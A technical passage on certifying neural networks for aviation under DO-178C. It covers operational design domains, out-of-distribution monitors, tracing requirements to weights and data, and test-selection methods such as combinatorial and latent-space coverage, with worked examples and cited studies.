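When the inputs are a few numbers from sensors, engineers can define the input space exactly. They commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. This set, the Cartesian product of the ranges, is a rectangle when there are two inputs. Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, objects in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this method treats the inputs as independent, although sensor readings of the same physical surroundings often vary together. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the data points.

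Suppose a network receives the altitude *h* in kilometres and the air temperature *T* in degrees Celsius (the figures here are invented). In the training data, the temperature at sea level lies between 5 and 25 degrees and falls by 6.5 degrees per kilometre, up to an altitude of 10 km. The two candidate domains are:

- Product: 0 ≤ h ≤ 10 and −60 ≤ T ≤ 25.
- Convex hull: 0 ≤ h ≤ 10 and 5 − 6.5h ≤ T ≤ 25 − 6.5h.

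The hull fills less than a quarter of the rectangle. With three independent pairs of inputs like this one, the hull would fill only about 1.3% of the resulting six-dimensional box.

Let the network be a single ReLU unit,

N(h, T) = max(0, 0.05h + 0.02T),

and let the requirement be that its output never exceeds 0.6. Over the rectangle, a proof tool returns the counterexample *h* = 10, *T* = 25, where the output is 1.0. But the air at 10 km is never at 25 °C, so the engineers have learned nothing about the aircraft, and Liu says that counterexamples outside the ODD are not meaningful for certification. Over the hull, the highest output must occur at one of the four corners, because this function is convex. The outputs there are 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the requirement holds.

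The rectangle at least errs on the safe side, because a requirement that holds over all of it also holds for every combination that can occur within those ranges. The hull can leave out combinations that occur, because it depends on which days the data covered. For example, an aircraft may well take off at sea level at −20 °C in an ordinary Arctic winter. The rectangle includes that point but the hull does not, so a proof over the hull would not cover that takeoff.

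A hull can also include impossible combinations if the true relation between inputs bends. Real air stops cooling with altitude at about 11 km. If the data ran up to 20 km with the same spread of temperatures, the hull would allow −14 °C at 11 km, where the warmest reading was −46.5 °C. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that hulls don't account for how densely the data fill them and scale poorly as the number of inputs grows.

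Their own method starts from the product and removes combinations for stated reasons. It distinguishes between dependencies that follow from physics, which engineers can write as exact constraints, and statistical ones, which they estimate from data. Removing a combination only because it is improbable would need the regulator's agreement. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs include a relative altitude of up to 1,500 feet and vertical speeds of up to 3,200 feet a minute for each aircraft. In the last five seconds before the aircraft pass, they can close a vertical gap of at most about 530 feet, so an intruder 1,500 feet above is no longer a threat. Constraints of this kind cut the space they had to cover by about 60%.

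But an irrelevant combination can still occur, and the network will give some advice when it does, as with the intruder at 1,500 feet. Removing the case is reasonable for a proof that the system prevents collisions, but not for a proof that it never orders a needless dive.

### Detecting inputs outside the domain

Evidence that applies only inside the domain is of little use if nobody notices when the aircraft leaves it. EASA therefore asks developers to write requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

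These monitors are meant to detect different problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a European sign that the network failed to learn is inside it, so an ODD check would not reveal that failure.

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for their runway detector and applied them one after another. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors, are within the stated ranges. The second calculates four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third rejects a detection if values inside the network are unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

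They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By that strict standard, the network alone was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The figures below are percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
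|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of images with no monitor. It was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the position monitor's stated ranges and 20% of those inside, so staying inside this ODD gave almost no extra assurance that the output was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. However, the detector was small, and they chose a simple version of the image monitor to illustrate the principle.

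The image monitor's performance varied widely on degraded images. In the thickest simulated fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the network was right on most of them. Those rejections were correct as domain checks because the stated conditions exclude fog, but they were often wrong as predictions of error. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor accepted 85% of those.

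*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works in the opposite direction, deriving a readable ODD from the conditions in which an object detector performed reliably on its training data. This ties the boundary more closely to the network's performance. But a boundary that excludes the conditions where the network performs poorly may also exclude some of the roads the car will drive on.

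A safety argument that relies on a monitor also needs evidence that the monitor works. A check that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway is ordinary software, and Dario and colleagues note that developers can verify and certify such rules. Developers must also show that the position sensor is accurate enough and does not fail together with the camera.

The other two monitors take their thresholds from training data, and their requirement would be something like "reject images unlike those in the training set". Engineers have no complete definition of "unlike", and no finite test set can represent everything outside the domain. A miss rate measured on fog does not carry over to frosted glass, let alone to a condition nobody thought to simulate.

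## Tracing requirements to weights, and treating weights as data

DO-178C requires engineers to link each requirement to the design and code that implement it and the tests that check it. For a neural network, they can trace a requirement to the file of weights, but not to particular weights within it.

### What trace links are for

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace link as just a comment above a function, giving the number of a requirement. The comment proves nothing, but the engineer who writes it has to think of a reason for the function to exist.

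Missing links expose two kinds of mistake. If a requirement has no link to any code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. Code with no link to any requirement may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C added the term "extraneous code" for code that traces to no system or software requirement.

Links also help engineers judge the effect of a change. Suppose the threshold in the landing-configuration warning rises from 500 to 600 feet. The links lead from HLR-1 to LLR-1, one line of code and the tests. T4, which expects no warning at 500 feet, is now wrong, and the team needs new tests at 599 and 600 feet. The team can also see that it doesn't have to change the scheduler or LLR-2, which deals with gear and flaps.

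### Why the links stop at the weights

LLR-2 is simple enough to build as a network by hand. Let *l*, *g* and *f* equal 1 when the aircraft is low, the gear is up and the flaps are up, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units and a subtraction are enough:

h₁ = max(0, g + f + 2l − 2)

h₂ = max(0, g + f + 2l − 3)

warning = h₁ − h₂

The output is 1 in the three cases that call for a warning and 0 in the other five. But no single number in these formulas implements "the flaps are up" or "keep the warning off". If the bias in the first unit changes from −2 to −1, the output changes in five of the eight cases. Three of those cases fall under HLR-1 and two under HLR-2, so a trace link from that number would have to lead to both requirements. A link from either requirement would also have to lead to several numbers, because each output depends on several of them at once.

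A person can still explain this network, because a person designed it and it has only two units. A trained network may have millions of weights, and a training program chose them all together to reduce a single measure of error. Trace links to such a network lose all three of their uses:

- *Missing functions.* A link from "detect people in wheelchairs" would lead to the whole weight file, whether or not the network can detect them.
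- *Unexplained code.* Every weight would have a link to every requirement, so none would stand out as unexplained.
- *Changes.* If engineers retrain the network to add one function, any of the weights can move. They can't tell which of the old functions the change has affected, so they have to repeat all the tests.

Of the three losses, the last is the easiest to compensate for, because a computer can rerun a large set of test images overnight.

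Derived requirements disappear as well. Engineers recognise one, such as LLR-3, because it has no link to a higher-level requirement. Suppose the signs in every training image for an airport-sign detector stand on grass, and the network learns to rely on the green around them. That is a design choice that affects safety. If a programmer had made it, it would appear as a derived requirement, and a safety engineer would ask what happens in snow. In the network, it exists only as a pattern spread over many weights, so nobody knows there is anything to report.

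### Where the network stands in the hierarchy

DO-178C doesn't mention neural networks, so a developer has to decide what to treat as low-level requirements. Researchers have made different choices. Dmitriev and colleagues changed part of their own scheme between their Level D analysis and *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Level C system that recognises airport signs in camera images.

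| Proposal | High-level requirements | Low-level requirements | Place of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues, Level D analysis | Written text | Trained network | Low-level requirements |
| Dmitriev and colleagues, Runway Sign Classifier | Data sets, with written data requirements above them | Trained networks | Low-level requirements |
| Aravantinos and Diehl | Written text | Training data, network architecture and training settings | Source code |

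A trained network fits the definition of low-level requirements because a programmer who has its layers and weights can write the inference code without further information. In their Level D analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues take this idea from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, in which engineers design software as an executable model and produce code from it. Everything above the network is then ordinary text that people can review. The link from that text to the network is still difficult, but Level D does not require developers to address it because the objectives that cover it begin at Level C.

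One of those objectives is to show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. A reviewer of ordinary software can do this by comparing two texts, but Dmitriev and colleagues test the sign classifier's networks on images instead. A later objective is to show that the executable code complies with the low-level requirements, and they propose to meet it by running the code and the network side by side. Agreement would show that the code reproduces the network, including any mistakes the network has learned.

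They call the data sets high-level requirements because the data directly define the system's behaviour. This is useful because developers then have to check the data for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the written requirements above them. However, a collection of images lacks the qualities of a requirement, even if it is called one. There is also still a step that nobody can trace, now from images to weights.

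They could not meet two objectives: identifying derived low-level requirements, and tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones. They use the system's architecture to justify both, along with three others. Two different networks, trained on images from two different flight simulators, process the same scene. A monitor blocks the output unless both report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. The area that their two boxes share has to be at least 32% of the area they cover together, a loose limit chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

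This arrangement can keep behavior peculiar to one network from reaching the crew, but it doesn't reveal what that behavior is, and it can't stop behavior that both networks share. Both data sets must meet the same written data requirements, which specify images at dawn, in the morning, in the afternoon and at dusk but not at night. If both networks misread illuminated signs in the same way, the monitor won't catch the error. Dmitriev and colleagues also note that EASA's guidance for machine learning has no objectives corresponding to these two, so a developer who follows it would not have to confront the gap.

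Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the functions people give to deep networks generally have no low-level requirements, because if engineers could break a function into smaller, precise parts, they could program those parts by hand. This claim is too strong for networks that only compress a known table, but it fits computer vision, which they mainly have in mind. In place of such requirements, they use the training data, the architecture and the settings of the training run, including the random seeds and software versions, because together these contain enough information to produce the code. The weights then take the place of compiled or generated code.

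This approach is attractive because people chose everything on the level above the weights, so a reviewer can ask them why. Its weak point is the training program, which serves as the code generator. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that engineers also need an argument for trusting an ordinary code generator, but they can at least read the code it produces.

### Tracing to data instead

Regulators and developers have mostly responded by tracing things other than weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants traceability to cover the data and the learning process, so that engineers can reconstruct how each version of a model came about. They also report that the FAA, in its roadmap, still expects developers to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements.

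In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and other engineers at the aviation company Xwing observe that if training and inference are deterministic, the output depends on only five things: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the inference code and the input image. The first four are fixed before the flight. If the developer keeps every version of them, an investigator can find out exactly which data and code produced a faulty detector. This recovers part of what trace links do for changes, since engineers know what went into each version, but it gives no reason for any particular weight.

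Tracing the data up to the requirements is also difficult. Suppose the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every image in the training set shows a town, so every image traces to the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl object that such a link justifies no particular image. They propose adding a domain coverage model, a document between the requirements and the data that divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image then traces to a part. The division is too coarse to be useful if too many images trace to the same part, and too fine for the developer ever to fill if too few do. They don't specify how many is too many or too few, and they accept that engineers may have to adjust the coverage model after seeing the data.

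The Runway Sign Classifier contains something close to a domain coverage model. Its data requirements ask for sign images

- from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego);
- in four kinds of weather (fair, rain, snow and fog);
- at four times of day;
- in three ranges each of distance from the sign, camera height and sideways offset.

Dmitriev and colleagues tagged the image files with these conditions and wrote a tool that turns the tags into links in both directions. They used the trace matrix it produced to check a sample of the images against the requirements. The published matrix has 552 items, and every requirement listed in it has images. Snow has 48 images, San Diego has 48, and fog has 96.

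The combinations look very different. The conditions allow

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

of them. Even if no two images shared a combination, at least 744 combinations (57%) would have no image at all. Snow appears in 324 combinations, and its 48 images can cover at most 15% of them. The matrix lists totals for each condition separately, so a reader cannot tell whether any image shows, for example, a Boston sign in fog at dusk. For distance and height it gives only one total each, 552, without dividing the images among the three ranges.

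The 108 empty combinations that involve snow in San Diego don't matter, because it almost never snows there. A network may well handle fog at dusk after seeing fog in the morning and dusk in fair weather, but links between images and requirements provide no evidence that it will generalise this way. The data requirements specify individual conditions, not their combinations, so a data set can satisfy every requirement and still leave out most of the combinations the aircraft will meet.

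The matrix does show one gap of the kind that tracing is supposed to find. The four weather totals add up to 480, so at least 72 of the 552 items have no weather tag. Either somebody forgot to tag them or they show weather that no requirement mentions. A developer can find out which by looking at the images, whereas no one can work out what an unexplained weight is for by looking at it.

Aravantinos and Diehl also want to trace the engineers' decisions. Engineers choose an architecture and training settings largely by trial and error, so often the only justification for a version is that it did better than the one before. Each new version would therefore link to its predecessor and the predecessor's score, and a reviewer could check that every step was an improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming to have found it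 by luck at the first attempt. Limiting how much a network may change between versions would make this harder, but might rule out good designs that only work once they have enough layers.

A conference rejected their paper, and they published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer liked the links between versions but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirements. That objection applies to every scheme in which the links end at the data. Such links can show that the network was given rainy images, but testing is needed to show whether it learned anything from them.

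### Whether interpretability research could supply the links

A program could extend the links by tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl considered this in 2018 and dismissed it because nobody could say what a single neuron was for, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the result. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have since made progress on that problem. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the main approaches. Sparse dictionary learning breaks the values inside a running network, called activations, into features that are easier to interpret. Circuit tracing follows the computation from one feature to the next, and newer methods extend it to larger models.

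For certification, such explanations would have to work in both directions. If researchers found the features that respond to snow-covered signs, they would have a plausible and useful link from a requirement to part of the network. Tracing in the other direction is much harder, because every part of the network would need a requirement that explains it. Both methods rely on activations recorded on particular inputs. They can explain what a feature did on those inputs, but the feature may do something else on inputs that nobody tried.

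Ahmed tested a more direct method, in which a language model reads the weights as a reviewer would read code. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 parameters. The model had no tools, so it could not run the networks.

The model found some real structure in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the weights of the last layer separate the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs. But this pattern describes only a small part of each network. The direction that separates the two groups accounts for about 28% of the variation in the last layer's weights, and the model reported that it had only sampled the middle layers.

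The model's explanations were also unreliable. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, the model still found the two groups, but it named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a satellite photograph classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a network trained on animal pictures. When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each array of a CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy fell to 7.78%, which is worse than chance, but the model still named CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence. Used as a reviewer, such a model would supply trace links even for a network that no longer works.

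These were mostly single runs with one model, and systems built for the purpose do better. Ahmed cites a language model trained to read weights that reached up to 99% accuracy in simulating small transformers, the type of network behind language models. But someone can calculate what a network will output without knowing which requirement any of its weights serves. Interpretability can currently give a reviewer ideas about what to test, but it is far from providing the complete two-way account that DO-178C expects of trace data.

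### Weights as a parameter data item

If weights can't be traced like code, a developer might prefer to treat them as data. DO-178C has a category, parameter data items (PDIs), for data that change what software does without changing the executable code. Typical examples are configuration tables and databases. A weight file fits this description well.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so the researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, trained a network to estimate it at take-off. The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps. The researchers assume the estimator needs Level C assurance.

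Their practical argument for the PDI is that the inference algorithm rarely changes, while the developer may want to retrain the network whenever more flight data come in. If the weights are a separate item, the developer can load new ones without changing the code or its requirements, reviews and test records. The code has to be robust to any file with the right structure and attributes, and the records have to allow the data to be managed separately. Ordinary software engineering can meet both conditions.

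DO-178C also sets conditions on the file's contents, which are given in full in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022), a discussion paper from a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Objective 8, which applies at Levels A to D, requires the file to match the structure defined in the high-level requirements and contain nothing else. Each element must also "have the correct value, to be consistent with other data elements". Objective 9 applies at Levels A to C: "All elements of the Parameter Data Item File have been covered during verification."

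To see what these rules are for, suppose a lookup table gives an aircraft's stopping distance for each combination of speed and runway condition.

| What DO-178C asks of an element | Cell in the stopping-distance table | Weight in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Defined structure and attributes | Rows, columns, units and range | Size of each array and number format |
| Correct value | Engineers can calculate or measure it | No requirement determines it |
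| Consistency with other elements | Distance must not fall as speed rises | No known rule for individual weights |
| Coverage in verification | A test looks up the cell and checks the answer | A test uses the weight together with thousands of others |

A weight has no correct value even when the network's behaviour is perfectly specified. In the hand-built warning network, multiply every number inside the first unit by 5 and then multiply the unit's output by 0.2:

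h₁ = max(0, 5g + 5f + 10l − 10)

warning = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The warning is unchanged for every input, but the weight on *g* in that unit has changed from 1 to 5. Neither value is more correct. Any ReLU unit allows this rescaling by any positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

The FAA document says that the high-level requirements should give the value of each element "when applicable". A developer could argue that this doesn't apply to weights. But the values must still be correct to meet objective 8, so the developer would need another definition of "correct".

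The obvious standard for each weight is the value that training produced. Valot and colleagues require the deployed network's outputs to match the trained network's bit for bit. Meeting this requirement shows that the aircraft received the intended network. Whether that network performs well depends on all the weights together, and they test this statistically. On flight data kept out of training, the average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. This is sensible engineering, but it replaces a judgement about each weight with one about the whole file of weights.

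Objective 9 raises the tracing problem again. The Forum for Aeronautical Software compares the objective to structural coverage for code and suggests that one way to meet it is with trace data linking each element to its test cases and results. A reviewer can use such links to find which test would have caught a wrong cell in a lookup table, but in a network nearly every weight would be linked to every test.

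ISO 26262 has similar provisions for calibration data, the parameter values that engineers set after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed. The standard requires engineers to specify the data's valid values, purpose, range and units, along with any known dependencies between values, and to protect safety-related values against unintended changes. A carmaker can give a weight a range and protect the weight file with a checksum, but stating the purpose of an individual weight would be as difficult as writing its trace link.

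In their Level D analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues reject the PDI route because of a further condition in the same part of DO-178C, which requires the developer to verify all behaviour of the executable code that results from the file's contents. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network that nobody can understand. This objection is stronger than the one about correct values, because a regulator who agreed to judge the weights as a set would still need to know what the set does.

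Whether a developer can verify a network's behaviour completely depends on the size of the input space, not on the number of weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system whose inputs take only a limited number of discrete values. The developer runs every allowed input, compares each output with a formally defined right answer and corrects the errors that remain. This verifies all the behaviour that results from the weights, although no weight has a correct value of its own. A camera image has far too many possible values to test them all.

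In some networks, individual weights do have a purpose. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from a written specification, without any training. They proved 12 of 15 networks exact for every input in a stated domain, one of them after a correction. That network calculates the day of the week, and the model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, which put every answer off by one day. The constant had a correct value within that design, and a person could identify what it was for.

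The method needs an exact specification, so it can't produce a pedestrian detector. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. But their networks can be used to measure how well tests find a wrong weight. They altered one weight at a time, and 567 of these alterations made a network inexact. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567, or 7.4%.

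## Choosing test cases in high-dimensional input spaces

Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed thousands of random inputs to test very small networks and still missed some of the wrong weights. Testers of ordinary software need far fewer inputs because they choose them deliberately, but their rules for choosing depend on an assumption that does not hold for a trained network.

### Equivalence classes and boundary values

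Under DO-178C, testers should exercise numeric inputs using equivalence classes and boundary values. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the program should handle in the same way. In the landing-configuration warning, if the gear is up, heights below 500 feet form one class and heights of 500 feet or more form another. Testers try at least one height from each class, plus the boundary values 499 and 500, because programmers often misplace a boundary. If someone had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the output would be wrong only at 500 feet.

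The method assumes that the program treats all members of a class alike, so testing one member gives evidence about the others. A special case for 312 feet in the warning's code would break this assumption, but a reviewer would see it.

Testers of a pedestrian detector can put all images of a person crossing the road into one class. But that class comes from a human concept, and nothing in the weights shows that the network groups the images the same way.

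### Nearly identical images with different outputs

Adversarial examples show that when a neural network passes a test on one input, it often doesn't follow that it will pass on others in the same class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no real difference, but the network's output changes. A human tester would put the original and altered images in the same class, so testing only one of them could miss the failure.

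Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

That can easily switch a unit on, even though no pixel has changed by more than three shades out of 256. With a single input, the same change would have raised the sum by only 0.0001.

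The number of pixels also rules out testing every combination of extreme values. Five numeric inputs, each at its lowest or highest value, have 2⁵ = 32 such combinations, and a tester can run them all. A 10,000-pixel image has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

It is less clear how much adversarial examples matter for safety. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) say that altering pixels can produce images so unlikely that fixing the errors might not make the system more reliable. Unless there is an attacker, nobody alters 10,000 pixels between the camera and the network. But adversarial examples still refute the assumption behind equivalence classes, so testers need another reason to generalise from the images they tried.

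### Local robustness

One response is to turn the assumption into a requirement. A network is locally robust at an input *x* if its output class *N* stays the same for every input within a distance ε:

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Engineers still have to choose how to measure distance. They can use the largest change to any pixel, or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01 by the first measure and 1 by the second. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives 1 by both. The single-pixel change is therefore 100 times larger than the other by the first measure, but the same size by the second. Neither measure was designed to match what people notice.

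The value of ε doesn't follow from any requirement on the aircraft or car either. The experiments by Hu and colleagues on human vision are one way to set such a limit, though they used a different measure of change. The formula also applies to only one *x* at a time, so engineers still have to choose test images. And it compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a robust network can still be wrong.

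Engineers can't avoid these choices by requiring robustness everywhere. If ε is 0.01 for each pixel, a tester can get from any image to any other in 100 steps, and robustness at every step would force the network to give the same answer for all images. The answer has to change somewhere between an image with a pedestrian and an image without one, but engineers can't specify where without a definition of a pedestrian, which they don't have.

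In DO-178C, "robustness" means the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. A robustness test of the landing warning might send it a height of −32,768 feet, as a failed sensor could, and check the response. Local robustness, however, concerns small changes to ordinary inputs. A detector could be locally robust at every test image and still report a pedestrian when the camera is disconnected, so proving local robustness does not meet the DO-178C objective on robustness.

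Tools can prove local robustness for some networks and images. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools that competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. A typical problem consists of one network, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The rules allow six hours per set, which is enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won the competition, but Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

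One such proof covers far more images than testing could. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can be up to one shade lighter or darker, the proof covers up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images. But as with the runway images, these usually don't include a copy of the image shifted sideways.

### Covering combinations of scene attributes

Testers can also choose test cases by scene conditions instead of pixels. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues do this at Bosch for a pedestrian-detection function. They describe each scene by attributes such as clothing, body size, time of day, type of intersection and weather. Testing every combination is infeasible, because even ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

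Combinatorial testing requires only a *t*-way test set, in which every combination of values of any *t* attributes appears in at least one test. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, gives an example with four tests and four yes/no variables. The labels here are invented.

| Test | Rain | Night | Child | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
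| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 24 combinations in all. These tests cover 19 of them, or 79%. Every value appears at least once, but no test includes rain at night or a child by day. Five better-chosen tests would cover all 24, while testing every combination of all four attributes would take 16.

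The Runway Sign Classifier's trace matrix gives separate totals for each condition, so it is a one-way check, which covers conditions individually rather than in combination. The six conditions form 166 pairs of values, and a standard design would cover all of them with at most 25 images. *ComOpT* (2021), which generates driving scenarios, can exclude unwanted combinations while maximising coverage of the rest.

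The case for small values of *t* is that failures often depend on only a few conditions at once. In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the car's Autopilot system failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky, which NIST counts as two factors. NIST also cites a 2023 experiment on automated driving systems by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way tests found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while search-based and random tests did not always do so.

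A coverage figure depends on how testers define the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, alters both the image and the question. If testers treat the altered image and the altered question as two factors, two-way coverage requires every combination. If they instead split each alteration into type and strength, they have more factors, and a much smaller test set counts as full two-way coverage.

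A more basic problem is that each combination still contains countless images. "Boston, fog, dusk" is another class defined by people, and a correct answer on one image in it is weak evidence that the network will get the next one right. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that ISO/PAS 21448, an automotive specification on hazards that arise without a malfunction, suggests combinatorial testing. The review also warns that the brittleness of neural networks makes it hard to argue that sampled scenarios sufficiently cover the operational design domain. Full coverage shows that the testers included every combination of the attributes they listed, but they need many images of each combination to show that the network handles it.

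### Searching for the frontier of misbehaviour

Boundary tests for the warning use the boundary stated in the requirement. A network's boundary is unknown, so Riccio and Tonella built a tool, DeepJanus, to find it. What they call the frontier of behaviours consists of pairs of similar inputs where the system behaves correctly on one and misbehaves on the other. People then judge whether the system should handle the failing inputs.

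DeepJanus doesn't alter pixels. It describes a handwritten digit by the control points of its curves, and a road by points along its centre line, so the altered inputs still look like digits and roads. The search works as follows:

1. Take an input that the system handles correctly, copy it, and move a control point in one of the copies.
2. Run the system on both members of the pair, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and give each a score that is positive for correct behaviour and negative for misbehaviour. For a digit, the score is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. For a car, it is the smallest margin left before the car's centre leaves the lane.
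3. Prefer pairs for which the product of the two scores is low. It is negative when exactly one member fails.
4. Also prefer pairs with a high value of

   distance to the nearest saved pair − *k* × distance between m₁ and m₂,

   where *k* is a constant. This spreads the search along the frontier and keeps the members of each pair close together.
5. Save the frontier pairs that differ enough from those already saved, alter the best candidates again, and repeat.

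Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each of two systems, one tested on images of digits and the other on roads. Crowdworkers looked at 90 failing digit images from each version. A road counted as valid if its tightest curve met the American design guideline, a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles an hour.

| Measure | Well-trained version | Poorly trained version |
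|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier: accuracy on ordinary test images | 99.11% | 84.34% |
| Digit classifier: failing images that people read correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Lane keeping: failing roads that meet the guideline | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |

The road result is useful to an engineer because it shows where each system failed. The better system failed almost only on roads that nobody should build, while the other, which had learned from a single wavy road, failed on many ordinary ones. The result applies only to road shape, because every simulated drive took place on a clear day.

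The digit result is less reassuring because crowdworkers correctly read 77% of the images that the better classifier got wrong, though only one person judged each image. A classifier with 99% accuracy was therefore failing on images within its task. Riccio and Tonella stress that people found these images hard to read, and the crowdworkers were less confident about them.

The method also requires a model of the input that a program can alter, such as curves that represent digits. Engineers can build such a model for roads, but modeling everything a street camera might see is much more work.

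### Covering a learned representation

Another group of methods learns the model of the input from data. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes each variable towards a standard normal distribution, so engineers know roughly how common each value is. One variable might correspond to the thickness of a pen stroke, though nobody chooses what the variables represent.

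*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) reduces images of digits to eight variables and divides each variable into three equally likely ranges. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and coverage is the share of these combinations that contain at least one test image. Images of a single digit covered between 14% and 30%, while a set with all ten digits covered 84%. The measure therefore reflects the variety of the test images, whereas the share of neurons they activated was about 73% in every case.

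The decoder can also produce new test images. In a second experiment, Byun and Rayadurgam gave it random latent values and a digit to draw, so each image came with its expected answer. A classifier with 99.15% accuracy got 1,000 of the 300,256 images wrong. A person checked these 1,000 in 28 minutes and accepted 663 as real faults. The other 337 were mislabelled or too confusing for a human to read.

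Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, object that covering every combination is infeasible for richer images. With 20 ranges per latent variable, some of their data sets would have about 10⁸¹ combinations. They first filter out images unlike the training data, then ignore latent variables that carry no information and count combinations of only three variables at a time. On images of simple shapes with known features, adding varied images usually raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many similar ones.

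Dola and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of faults found. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each test set contained all the images of the previous one, so coverage and the number of faults could only rise together.

In *CIT4DNN* (2024), Dola, McDaniel and colleagues use the same idea to generate tests. Their program builds a list of latent ranges that covers every feasible three-way combination, picks a point for each entry, and decodes it into an image. It can also restrict the points to rare regions of the latent space. The table compares the central 99% of the distribution with an outer region that contains only about one input in 10,000.

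| Images | Faults among common inputs | Faults among rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) |
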